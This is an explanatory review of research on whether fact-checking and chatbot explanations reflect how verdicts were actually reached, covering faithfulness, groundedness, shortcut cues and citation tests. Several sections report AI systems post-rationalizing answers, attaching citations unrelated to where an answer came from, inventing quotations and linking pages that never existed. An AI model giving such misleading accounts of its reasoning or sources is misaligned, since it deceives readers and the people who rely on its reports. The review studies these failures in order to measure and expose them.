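# Do Fact-Checking Explanations Show How the Verdict Was Reached?

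## What is a fact-checking explanation, and what makes it faithful?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge claims against evidence. A system searches for documents relevant to a claim and returns a label such as "supported" or "refuted", usually with a short text that gives the reason. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, note that professional fact-checkers can spend several hours or days on one claim, which is much of the reason for automating the job.

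The same survey divides the task into stages. Claim detection picks out statements worth checking, such as "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January", and leaves out ones like "water is wet". Evidence retrieval finds text, tables or other information about the claim. Verdict prediction compares the claim with the evidence and assigns a label, called the verdict. The part of the system that does this is the verifier. Justification production then gives the reason for the verdict. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) follows the claim that the director of the film *Legend* is English through these stages. Retrieval finds one snippet naming Brian Helgeland as the director and another stating that he holds only US citizenship. The verdict is "false", and the justification is that Helgeland, the director of *Legend*,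 is American and not English.

Guo and colleagues mention two quite different motives for attaching a justification to a verdict. Fact-checkers have to convince readers of their interpretation of the evidence, and a bare "false" often fails to persuade. The models inside an automated system are also opaque, so people want to know how the system arrived at its label. A paragraph of text can be very persuasive without explaining anything about how the system did so.

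Two datasets appear often in this research. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim supported, refuted or "not enough info" against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages, and for the first two labels they recorded the sentences that justify the label. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, paired with questions and answers drawn from the web. Each claim has a written justification and one of four verdicts, the fourth of which covers conflicting evidence and cherry-picking.

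### Forms of explanation

One FEVER claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County and another lists that county as the most populous, so the verdict is "supported". A highlight explanation of this verdict scores each word of the input by its estimated importance and shows the reader the highest-scoring words. The words or sentences that an explanation presents as the basis of the verdict are its rationale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) works through a version of this example in which the top words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", which don't show the reader how they relate to each other. Scoring pairs of phrases is more helpful because it can link "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence.

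The scores are estimates. Some methods delete a word and measure how much the output changes. Others use attention weights, the numbers inside a neural network that set how much each word contributes to the processing of the others. Attention weights have a poor record as estimates of a word's importance. Guo and colleagues cite studies in which removing high-attention words left the prediction unchanged, while some low-attention words were crucial.

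Free text is now the dominant form of explanation, according to Eldifrawi and colleagues, because readers find it easiest to follow. One kind is the chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Developers introduced it mainly to improve accuracy, and its use as an explanation came later.

Other explanations have more structure. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) describes deductive explanations, which link propositions in a chain. For example, daffodils belong to a genus of perennials, and perennials live at least two years, so a daffodil can live for more than two years. The paper also describes argumentative explanations, in which whole arguments support or attack one another. One argument against the claim that the King of the United States lives in the White House is that a republic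 has no king. Another is that the White House is the President's official residence. A third argument, that the President is the head of state, supports the second. Attacks are useful when the evidence conflicts or the verifier's confidence is low.

Systems also differ in the order in which they produce the verdict and the explanation. Eldifrawi and colleagues distinguish four arrangements: separate modules produce the verdict and justification independently, the verdict comes first and feeds the justification, the justification comes first and feeds the verdict, or one model produces both together. Sun writes the two sequential arrangements as probabilities, with input x, verdict y and explanation z. A predict-then-explain system draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). The explanation cannot have helped produce the verdict, though it may still accurately describe what did. An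 explain-then-predict system draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z). This order does not guarantee that the explanation affects the verdict, because the verdict step can also use the claim and evidence in x.

### What "faithful" means

Much later work relies on the distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw between plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. A text generator trained on human-written explanations can easily produce plausible but unfaithful ones, because the training favours text a person would write, whether or not it reflects the model's own process. Guo and colleagues brought both terms into fact-checking, along with readability, which is how accessible an explanation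 is to humans. On their account, a good justification reflects the model's reasoning whether or not the verdict is correct, so a wrong verdict can have a good explanation if the explanation exposes the mistake.

Groundedness, by contrast, is whether the evidence supports what the explanation states. This can be hard to judge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that half of some group had been vaccinated by 1 February, where the evidence puts the figure at 33% on 31 January. A justification may reason that such a jump in one day is unlikely, which combines a figure from the evidence with a common-sense judgement.

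Finally, an explanation is sound if its premises are true and support the verdict, regardless of how the verifier reached it. In a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu warned against confusing faithfulness with giving a correct argument for the task, because what counts as a correct argument does not depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2022), Ambsdorf points out that a model can therefore reach the right conclusion one way while its explanation describes a different, correct way to reach it.

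| Property | What one compares the explanation with |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | What people find convincing |
| Groundedness | The evidence |
| Soundness | The facts, and whether they support the verdict |
| Faithfulness | The process that produced the verdict |

Only the last row requires any access to the verifier.

The literature uses "faithful" for more than one of these rows. Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *REFLEX*, a paper on explainable fact-checking, acknowledge that the word has two established senses: consistency between a prediction and the reasoning behind it, and consistency with the surrounding context, such as a source text. Jacovi and Goldberg use the first sense. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, use the second, which is groundedness. They define faithfulness in a footnote as "the factual consistency between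 the explanation and the given evidence". Human annotators checked it by comparing ChatGPT's explanations with the source text, and most of the explanations failed. The annotators didn't need to know how any verdict was reached.

Kong and colleagues place their work in the second tradition, but they aim for an explanation "faithful to the predicted verdict", which means that the text agrees with the label. An explanation that argues for "refuted" passes that test whenever the verdict is "refuted", no matter what produced the label. So when a paper reports more faithful explanations, the first thing to check is what it compared them with.

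The same confusion appears in research on citations. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally affected the statement. They call the characteristic failure post-rationalization, in which the model produces an answer from its parametric knowledge (what training has stored in its weights) and then attaches a document that happens to fit. The broader term, post-hoc rationalization, covers any explanation made to fit a verdict that something else produced.

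### An invented example

Suppose someone claims that a city's unemployment rate doubled between 2019 and 2021. The evidence, a table of official statistics, gives 4.1% for 2019 and 6.0% for 2021. The verifier returns "refuted", with the justification that the rate rose from 4.1% to 6.0%, an increase of about 46%, and so did not double.

The justification is true, since a rise of 1.9 points from 4.1% is an increase of 46%, and doubling would have taken the rate to 8.2%. It is grounded, because both figures are in the table and the percentage follows from them. It is also sound, because anyone who accepts the figures should reject the claim. Most readers would probably find it convincing.

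Suppose the verifier had learned in training that claims containing the word "doubled" are usually false, and it based its verdict on that word alone. Or suppose its training data included an old newspaper article about the city's unemployment, and it based its verdict on that stored knowledge instead of the table. In either case, every sentence of the justification would still be true, but the justification would not correctly explain how the verifier reached its verdict.

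The system used the evidence to write the justification, since the figures 4.1 and 6.0 must have come from the table. This doesn't show whether the verdict depended on the same figures.

An explanation can also be faithful without being a sound argument. "Refuted, because claims with 'doubled' in them tend to be false" would be a faithful explanation of the first shortcut but a very weak argument about unemployment. Researchers disagree on whether a reader who has the sound argument also needs the faithful explanation.

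Such shortcuts are plausible. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that models trained on FEVER relied largely on indicative words in the claim to make their predictions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that 62% of the claims in the AVeriTeC test set are labelled refuted, a high share because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to work on. A program that always answered "refuted" would get 62% of those labels right without opening any documents.

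### Why reading the explanation cannot settle it

The text of the justification is the same in all three versions of the story, so readers can't use it to tell them apart. Wallat and colleagues give a simpler example. A model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that gives Berlin as the capital. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already had the answer and found a document that supported it.

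Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement of explanation quality as a measure of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human-written references doesn't work either, because it measures what the model ought to have done, not what it did. Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights reveal nothing about what the model relied on.

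The remaining option is to change something and see whether the output changes. A counterfactual test edits the input and checks whether the verdict and explanation change together. In the unemployment case, three edits would distinguish the three stories.

| Edit | Verifier compares the figures | Verifier relies on the word "doubled" | Verifier relies on a stored article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 6.0% to 8.2% in the table | Becomes "supported" | Stays "refuted" | Stays "refuted" |
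| Replace "doubled" with "rose to twice its earlier level" | Stays "refuted" | May change | Stays "refuted" |
| Give the city an invented name in claim and table | Stays "refuted" | Stays "refuted" | May change |

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) ran tests of this kind on a real question-answering model in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited the passage on him. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still available. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 52 of 371 statements (14%).

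Researchers can also manipulate the verdict itself. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) used a fact verifier that can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, forced it to keep a wrong verdict, and let it write the justification around that verdict. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one. In most of the others, the model rationalized the error with faulty logic or invented facts.

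Interventions have their own weaknesses. An edited input may look unlike anything in the training data, and the verdict may change for that reason alone. Sun stresses that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test is a proxy that relies on assumptions. An unchanged verdict can also mislead. For example, a verifier might refute the unemployment claim if either the figures contradict it or the word "doubled" appears. Changing the table to 8.2% leaves the verdict at "refuted" because the word is still there, so the evidence looks irrelevant. Rewording the claim to remove "doubled" while keeping the original table also leaves it at "refuted" because the figures still contradict the claim, so the word looks irrelevant. Only making both edits together shows that the verdict depends on the figures and the word.

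For such a verifier, the justification about 4.1% and 6.0% is partly right, because it gives one of two sufficient grounds and omits the other. Jacovi and Goldberg expected cases like this to be normal, since an explanation always simplifies what the model did and so will differ from the actual process somewhere. If the standard is all or nothing, a single counterexample is enough to show that any method is unfaithful. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which could vary across models, tasks and kinds of input.

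## Is what the explanation says found in the evidence it cites?

Outsiders can check groundedness without access to the verifier, and journalists have done it for thousands of chatbot answers. An explanation fails the check if it states a fact that appears nowhere in the evidence, cites a source that doesn't exist, or cites a real source that doesn't contain the statement. It also fails if it overgeneralizes, which means making a broader claim than the source supports.

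### Nine kinds of error

Kim and colleagues sorted the errors in fact-checking explanations into nine types, which they illustrate with a claim about the comedian Jeff Foxworthy. The claim credits him with a list of jokes about a nation founded by geniuses and run by idiots. It comes from PolitiHop, a dataset of political claims whose verdicts depend on combining several pieces of evidence. According to the evidence, fact-checkers found nothing credible to connect Foxworthy with the list. Web forum users credited it to Fritz Edmunds, who apparently posted it on a blog in 2013.

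| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic entity | Garbles a name, number or date from the source | The forum credited "Fritz Foxworthy" |
| Extrinsic entity | Adds a name that is not in the source | The forum credited Elon Musk |
| Intrinsic event | Misreports an event in the source | Fact-checkers found no evidence that a forum credited Edmunds |
| Extrinsic event | Adds an event | Foxworthy found that Edmunds wrote the "redneck" jokes |
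| Intrinsic noun phrase | Attaches a description to the wrong thing | The forum user, not the compiler, becomes "original" |
| Extrinsic noun phrase | Adds a description | The forum user becomes "mysterious" |
| Reasoning coherence | The steps do not hang together | The failed search concerns only a list "that touches on abortion" |
| Overgeneralization | Concludes more than the evidence allows | Edmunds spread the rumour and blamed Foxworthy |
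| Irrelevant evidence | Includes material with no bearing on the claim | Foxworthy is famous for his "redneck" jokes |

Intrinsic errors distort something in the source, and extrinsic errors add something that isn't there. Searching the evidence for "Elon Musk" would reveal the second error in the table. The overgeneralization is harder to catch because the source mentions Edmunds, Foxworthy and the list, but not the accusation.

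The typology covers more than groundedness, so an explanation can fail this test without inventing anything. The last example is grounded, since the evidence does mention that Foxworthy is famous for the "redneck" jokes, but it is irrelevant. Incoherent reasoning is closer to a failure of soundness.

### An early test with GPT-3.5

Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, write explanations for PolitiHop claims. Crowd workers then checked 20 explanations per method, sentence by sentence, for the nine types of error. With a plain instruction and no examples (a "zero-shot" prompt), 20% of the explanations had no errors. When the model first wrote out a chain of thought, 5% had none.

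The paper's own method, multi-agent debate refinement, gives several copies of the model different jobs. Two debaters criticise a draft explanation, one with the list of nine errors and the other without it. Each then reads the other's criticism and revises its own, adding what it missed and deleting what was wrong. After each round, up to a fixed limit, a judge decides whether the two agree. A refiner then rewrites the draft using both sets of criticism. The researchers compared this with self-refinement, in which a single copy of the model criticises and rewrites its own draft.

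| Method | Explanations without errors | Errors in all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4 of 20 | 25 |
| Chain of thought | 1 of 20 | 42 |
| Self-refinement | 4 of 20 | 32 |
| Multi-agent debate | 6 of 20 | 17 |

Debate beat the plain prompt by only two explanations, and a sample of twenty is too small to show much. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 8% to 42% for the plain prompt and from about 15% to 52% for debate, so the data are consistent with a large improvement, no improvement or even a small loss. They do suggest that GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, made errors in most of its explanations on this dataset.

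The comparison with automatic scoring is less dated. GPT-4 Turbo rated the explanations from all four methods for consistency with the evidence, under four sets of instructions, and every average fell between 4.70 and 4.99 out of 5. Chain of thought scored up to 4.96, although only one in 20 of its explanations was free of errors. The researchers also computed Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The highest value was 0.150, when GPT-4 Turbo judged sentence by sentence with the error list, and the lowest was 0.008. Larger studies of groundedness often use a language model as the judge, so it matters a good deal whether that model has been compared with human judges.

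### Hiding a citation and asking where it belongs

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tested whether generated explanations cite their evidence accurately. They gave a language model a claim, its verdict and a set of numbered evidence passages, and asked for an explanation that cites the passages by number. Then they picked one passage, deleted every citation of it from the explanation, and asked annotators to find the sentences that should cite it. If the model cited its evidence accurately, the annotators should be able to put the citations back.

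One of their claims is that Facebook will donate a dollar each time someone shares a photograph of a sick boy. Passage 9 states that Facebook doesn't donate according to shares or comments. Suppose one sentence of the explanation originally cited passage 9, and an annotator picks that sentence plus another about how scammers profit. Precision, the fraction of the picks that are right, is 1/2. Recall, the fraction of the original citing sentences that the annotator found, is 1. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

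F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

The researchers tested this on 100 PolitiHop claims with 68 annotators, five to a claim. GPT-4's explanations had the highest average F1, at 0.74 when GPT-4 chose the passages itself and 0.63 when people had chosen them. GPT-3.5 scored just over 0.5 and Llama 2 scored 0.49. Llama 2 sometimes copied the sample citation numbers from its instructions. Scores varied widely between claims, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Some of the shortfall probably comes from annotators' mistakes, or from two passages that make the same point, so an F1 of 0.74 doesn't mean that a quarter of the citations were wrong.

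The annotators checked only one passage per claim. To check all the passages, Xing and colleagues used language models. GPT-4's labels agreed fairly well with people's, scoring 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two conventional entailment classifiers, which judge whether one text implies another, scored 0.34 and 0.29. They are given each sentence without its context, and a sentence such as "These posts are part of a scam" is hard to judge alone.

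With GPT-4 as annotator, 31% of GPT-4's explanations had accurate citations throughout when people had selected the evidence, and 9% when GPT-4 had selected it. Human annotators found the opposite order on single passages. The 31% is uncertain because it depends on the threshold and the annotator. Citations counted as accurate at an F1 of 0.6, which the annotator's half-right answer about Facebook would meet. For the same explanations, the figure was 66% when GPT-3.5 annotated them and 19% when Mistral, a small open model, did.

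More recent models still have trouble citing evidence precisely. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) required models to cite a document and the exact words in it that support each statement. The models reliably found relevant documents but did much worse at locating the exact words.

### Chatbots that choose their own sources

In the PolitiHop studies, the researchers gave the model its evidence, but chatbots with web search have to find their own. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims from fact-checking articles. They worded each claim six ways, some as a user who wants to check it would and others as a user who already believes it would, which made 600 conversations per assistant.

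A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, split every answer into single factual statements. For each statement, a search tool retrieved the five most relevant 500-character chunks from the pages the assistant had cited, and Llama judged whether they supported the statement. It found support for 86% of Perplexity's statements, 85% of GPT-5's, 83% of GPT-4o's and 74% of Qwen Chat's.

It isn't clear from these figures how much chatbots have improved on the 20% and 31% from the PolitiHop studies, because these figures count statements and the older ones count whole explanations. If 85% of statements have support and the failures fall at random, every statement in a ten-statement answer would have support only about 20% of the time (0.85^10 ≈ 0.20). Failures probably cluster in bad answers, so the real share would be higher, though still far below 85%.

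The method could understate support, because five short chunks may miss the supporting sentence. It could also overstate support, because Vykopal and colleagues checked any statement without its own citation against every source in the conversation, and GPT-5 cited 20 on average. They used Llama as the only judge and did no human annotation of their own, reasoning that it had correlated well with human judgments elsewhere.

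The study also assessed whether the sources were reliable. Grounding alone doesn't show this, since a statement copied accurately from a propaganda site is still fully grounded. For claims about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited around 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. Qwen Chat seldom cited unreliable pages, but in answers that cited at least one, about 60% of the statements relied on such pages.

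The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, audited AI assistants' answers to news questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced in May and June 2025. The journalists checked, among other things, whether the source an assistant gave supported its claims. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers overall. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

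Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible links to pages that had never existed, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on contentious topics. Asked about a strike by Birmingham refuse collectors, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third. It also reported that the German news programme Tagesschau had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the Tagesschau page it cited contains no such description. Finland's Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting anything.

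The 31% also counts answers with no sources, a problem mainly with Gemini. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged false attributions to that broadcaster. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in a round about six months earlier to 37%.

A later test of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, found that answers can become more accurate while their linked sources fully support them less often. The AI company Oumi used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. Search Engine Land reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. But according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study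 finds*, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures imply that answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%.

The Miami Herald describes an answer about the Bob Marley Museum that linked to a travel blog with inexact information on the opening and to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987 as the founding year. A reader who followed the links would not have learned the date. The newer model may answer more from parametric knowledge and less from the pages, or Google may only have changed how it picks the links, and Oumi's percentages are consistent with either explanation.

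Fact-checkers have found similar problems in their own field. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several chatbots gave it misinformation about fake images and false claims, both before and after it had written about them. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* describes an earlier case, in which an overview from Google's image search presented a fake picture of an attack on a train as a still from a BBC report. The overview linked to a real BBC article about the attack, so only a reader who opened the article and looked for the picture would have noticed the problem.

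Other tests from 2026 had more favorable results. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions, though the models attributed claims to sources inconsistently. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well on questions with a false premise, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR judged the answers against fact-checks from the company NewsGuard. But an answer can agree with a fact-check and still cite pages that don't support what the answer says, as many of Google's correct answers did.

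### Citations attached afterwards

Even a correct citation may not show where an answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited page supports the statement and also causally affected it. The chatbot audits test the first condition but not the second. Some systems fail the second by design, because they write the answer first and then search for a document to cite.

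The harder case is a model that reads documents and cites them as it writes its answer. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained specifically to give cited answers. The model answered real users' questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so adding it shouldn't lead the model to cite that passage.

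When the phrase was planted at the end of a random passage, the model cited that passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. The paper's abstract overstates this result when it says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited a passage containing a planted phrase under the most favourable conditions, and phrases aren't planted in ordinary use. The experiment also covers only one model. Khan and Bhuyan's similar test, with the Batman cartoon, moved 14% of citations.

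A misplaced citation shows that the model matches words when it cites, but not that the answer came from memory. Command R+ could have read "Emperor penguin" in the right passage, used it, and then cited another passage with the same words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) supports the point about word matching. It traced the internal computation that determines whether a model attaches a citation to a short factual answer, and found that the decision depends heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same entity appears in both the answer and the document.

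*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether models' answers came from the retrieved passages by changing a fact in every passage that contained it. If a treaty's date is changed from 1921 to 1931 and the model still answers 1921, the answer can't have come from the passages. Few answers came from memory (35 of 425 for the model Qwen2.5-7B), but the model attached a citation to all 35. The four larger models in the study attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their answers from memory, within a few percentage points of the rate for answers that did come from the passages.

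A groundedness check would catch every one of those citations, but only because the edit removed the old date from the passages. The original passages date the treaty to 1921, which is also the date the model remembers. A model that cites this readily would presumably cite the original passages for the date it remembered, and the check would pass the citation as correct.

### What perfect groundedness would leave open

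A fact-checker could pass all of these tests, with every statement supported and every citation correct, and still give selective explanations. When a claim has conflicting evidence, which has its own label in AVeriTeC, a writer could justify either "supported" or "refuted" by quoting only the evidence for that verdict. Both justifications would be fully grounded, so checking the quotations would not show which evidence, if any, had determined the verdict.

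The limit is even clearer in the set-up used by Xing and colleagues, who intended their explanation generator to add "a layer of interpretability" to a fact-checking classifier. The generator receives the claim, the evidence and the verdict, but nothing else about the classifier. If a developer replaced the classifier with one that calls every claim false, the explanations would stay the same for every claim that the original also called false. In the experiment, the verdicts came with the dataset, so there would have been no verifier for the explanations to be faithful to even if GPT-4 had scored a perfect F1 on all 100 claims.

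## Do trained verifiers use the evidence at all?

To test whether a verifier needs the evidence, researchers train or run it on the claim alone, on the evidence alone, and on both. A claim often doesn't contain the information needed to judge it, and the evidence alone doesn't show which claim is being judged. A verifier that compares the two should therefore do clearly better with both. If it does as well with only one, a high score is no sign that it compared them, and a justification that describes a comparison may describe something that never happened.

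Most of these tests date from 2019 to 2022. They used classifiers such as BERT, a 2018 Google language model, which researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on one fact-checking dataset at a time. Recent systems mostly use much larger language models, and several studies from 2026 repeat the tests on those.

### Wording cues in FEVER

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims in FEVER without any evidence. It labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. NSMN, the leading FEVER system at the time, was given the evidence and scored only about 8 points higher than BERT.

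The wording of FEVER's claims helped predict their labels, because annotators often made a claim false by adding a negation. Among training claims containing "did not", 83% were labelled "refuted", as were 90% of those containing "yet to" and 88% of those containing "failed to". One of the paper's examples is the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep failed to ever win Wimbledon, which was true until she won in July 2019. A verifier that relied on "failed to" would have called the claim false even before then, and its correct verdict afterwards would have been a coincidence.

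BERT's training text included Wikipedia, so it could also have picked up some of the answers there. To estimate how much this matters, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations that carry some knowledge of the world and 54.1% with random ones, so this kind of knowledge added only about three points.

They then built a test set in which the wording of the claim is useless. For each of 239 claim-evidence pairs, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state the opposite facts, and combined them in all four ways:

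| Claim | Evidence: he played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Evidence: he played for the Giants and no other team |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | Refuted | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | Supported | Refuted |

In the symmetric set, every claim appears once with each label, so a classifier that reads only claims gets exactly half right. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on this set, and NSMN's fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

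These low scores show that the models' verdicts often didn't match the evidence, but they don't show what the models relied on instead. Some of the new evidence is false, as with Johnson and the Giants, so a model that relied on stored facts would also score low.

Changing the training helped only partly. Schuster and colleagues raised BERT to 61.6% by giving more weight to training claims that went against the cues, such as true claims with "did not". *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reported a larger gain of 9.8 points. According to the figures in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), that brought BERT to about 66% on the symmetric set, still 18 points below its score on ordinary FEVER claims.

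### Search results that give away the verdict

FEVER's claims are artificial, so the cues in them might not matter for real claims. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) tested verifiers on 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, both fact-checking sites. The evidence for each claim was the text of the top ten Google results, excluding any from the site that had checked the claim.

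Models most often scored best when they were given only the evidence, without the claim. On PolitiFact, BERT's macro-F1 was 0.282 with the claim alone, 0.359 with the evidence alone and 0.292 with both. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The scores are low partly because PolitiFact has six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true". On Snopes, BERT's three scores were almost the same. Two simpler kinds of model gained little or nothing on PolitiFact from adding the claim to the evidence.

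It's strange that a model can judge a claim from the evidence alone. Hansen and colleagues point out that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could bring up the same evidence. If they do, a model that ignores the claim must get one of them wrong. The search results must therefore have differed between true and false claims in some way that revealed the label.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, found a likely reason. Removing one fact-checker's site leaves pages from other fact-checkers and from everyone who repeats them. Glockner and colleagues call evidence "leaked" if it contains information that existed only after someone had checked the claim. For a claim that Google Earth had found a woman stranded on a desert island, one search result from the site Truth or Fiction said the story was a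 hoax. For a claim about the singer Merle Haggard's will, a Pinterest post began "Fake news reports that".

They searched MultiFC, the dataset from which Hansen and colleagues took their claims, for telltale phrases and web addresses, and found leaks for 69.7% of the false or misleading claims. Checking by hand, they found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 claims the search had flagged and 32 of 100 it had not, which suggests that the true share is a little over three-quarters.

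The leaks made a large difference to BERT. Given the claim and the search results, including their titles, it correctly labelled 59.3% of PolitiFact claims with detected leaks, but only 25.9% of the others. Without the claim, using only the search results, it scored 59.2% and 23.0%. On Snopes, the gap between claims with and without detected leaks was smaller, at 11.5 points. The two groups have different mixtures of labels, so Glockner and colleagues also tested the same claims with leaked and with unleaked evidence, and the leaks still made a difference.

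A verifier may not have such help with a new claim. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before the fact-check, nobody had reason to publish a statement that making the vaccine would not kill sharks. They analysed fact-checks of 75 false claims and found that fact-checkers had refuted only 20 by finding evidence that contradicted the claim itself. For most of the rest, the fact-checkers had to trace where the claim came from and show that its source was wrong, misread or not credible.

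### Verdicts given when the evidence is missing

Another test is to remove the information that justified a correct verdict. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed sentences or short phrases from the evidence in FEVER and two similar datasets. They checked whether BERT and two related models still classified the evidence as sufficient, and asked people to judge whether it was.

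In 1,000 cases, all three classifiers treated the evidence left after a removal as enough for a verdict, but the annotators disagreed in 430 of them. This 43% is not the classifiers' failure rate across all removals, because the researchers deliberately sampled equal numbers of cases in which the classifiers all found the evidence sufficient, all found it insufficient, or disagreed with each other. When all three found the evidence insufficient, the annotators agreed 97% of the time.

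The type of missing information mattered too. The classifiers detected a missing date in 63% of cases but a missing adverb in only 21%. For example, one FEVER claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows only that he revised it. The worst results came from removing whole sentences in HoVer, a dataset whose claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Of the 200 cases in which all the classifiers found the remaining evidence sufficient, the annotators found it insufficient in 156.

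### The same tests on large language models

A large language model can judge claims without training on a fact-checking dataset, so it has less opportunity to learn that dataset's cues. But it was trained on far more text than BERT, and may be able to answer from that text without using the evidence.

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with three kinds of input. They used small samples from AVeriTeC and from ClimateCheck, a dataset of climate claims from social media.

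| Input | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Claim and evidence from a simple keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Claim and the dataset's own evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Claude did respond to the evidence it read, but for most claims it didn't need good evidence to give the right label. The dataset's own evidence improved its score by four claims on AVeriTeC and by one on ClimateCheck, which by the logic of the older tests would mean that almost none of its accuracy depends on the evidence. If Claude had ignored the evidence, though, all three rows would be about the same, and with poor search results it got 27 fewer claims right on AVeriTeC. Some of those lost answers may have been reasonable, since a verifier with useless documents should answer "not enough evidence", which the dataset counts as an error when better evidence exists.

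*CaseFacts* (2026) found a milder version of this with claims about US Supreme Court decisions. A language model gave the right verdict for 60.0% of claims without web search and 57.4% with it.

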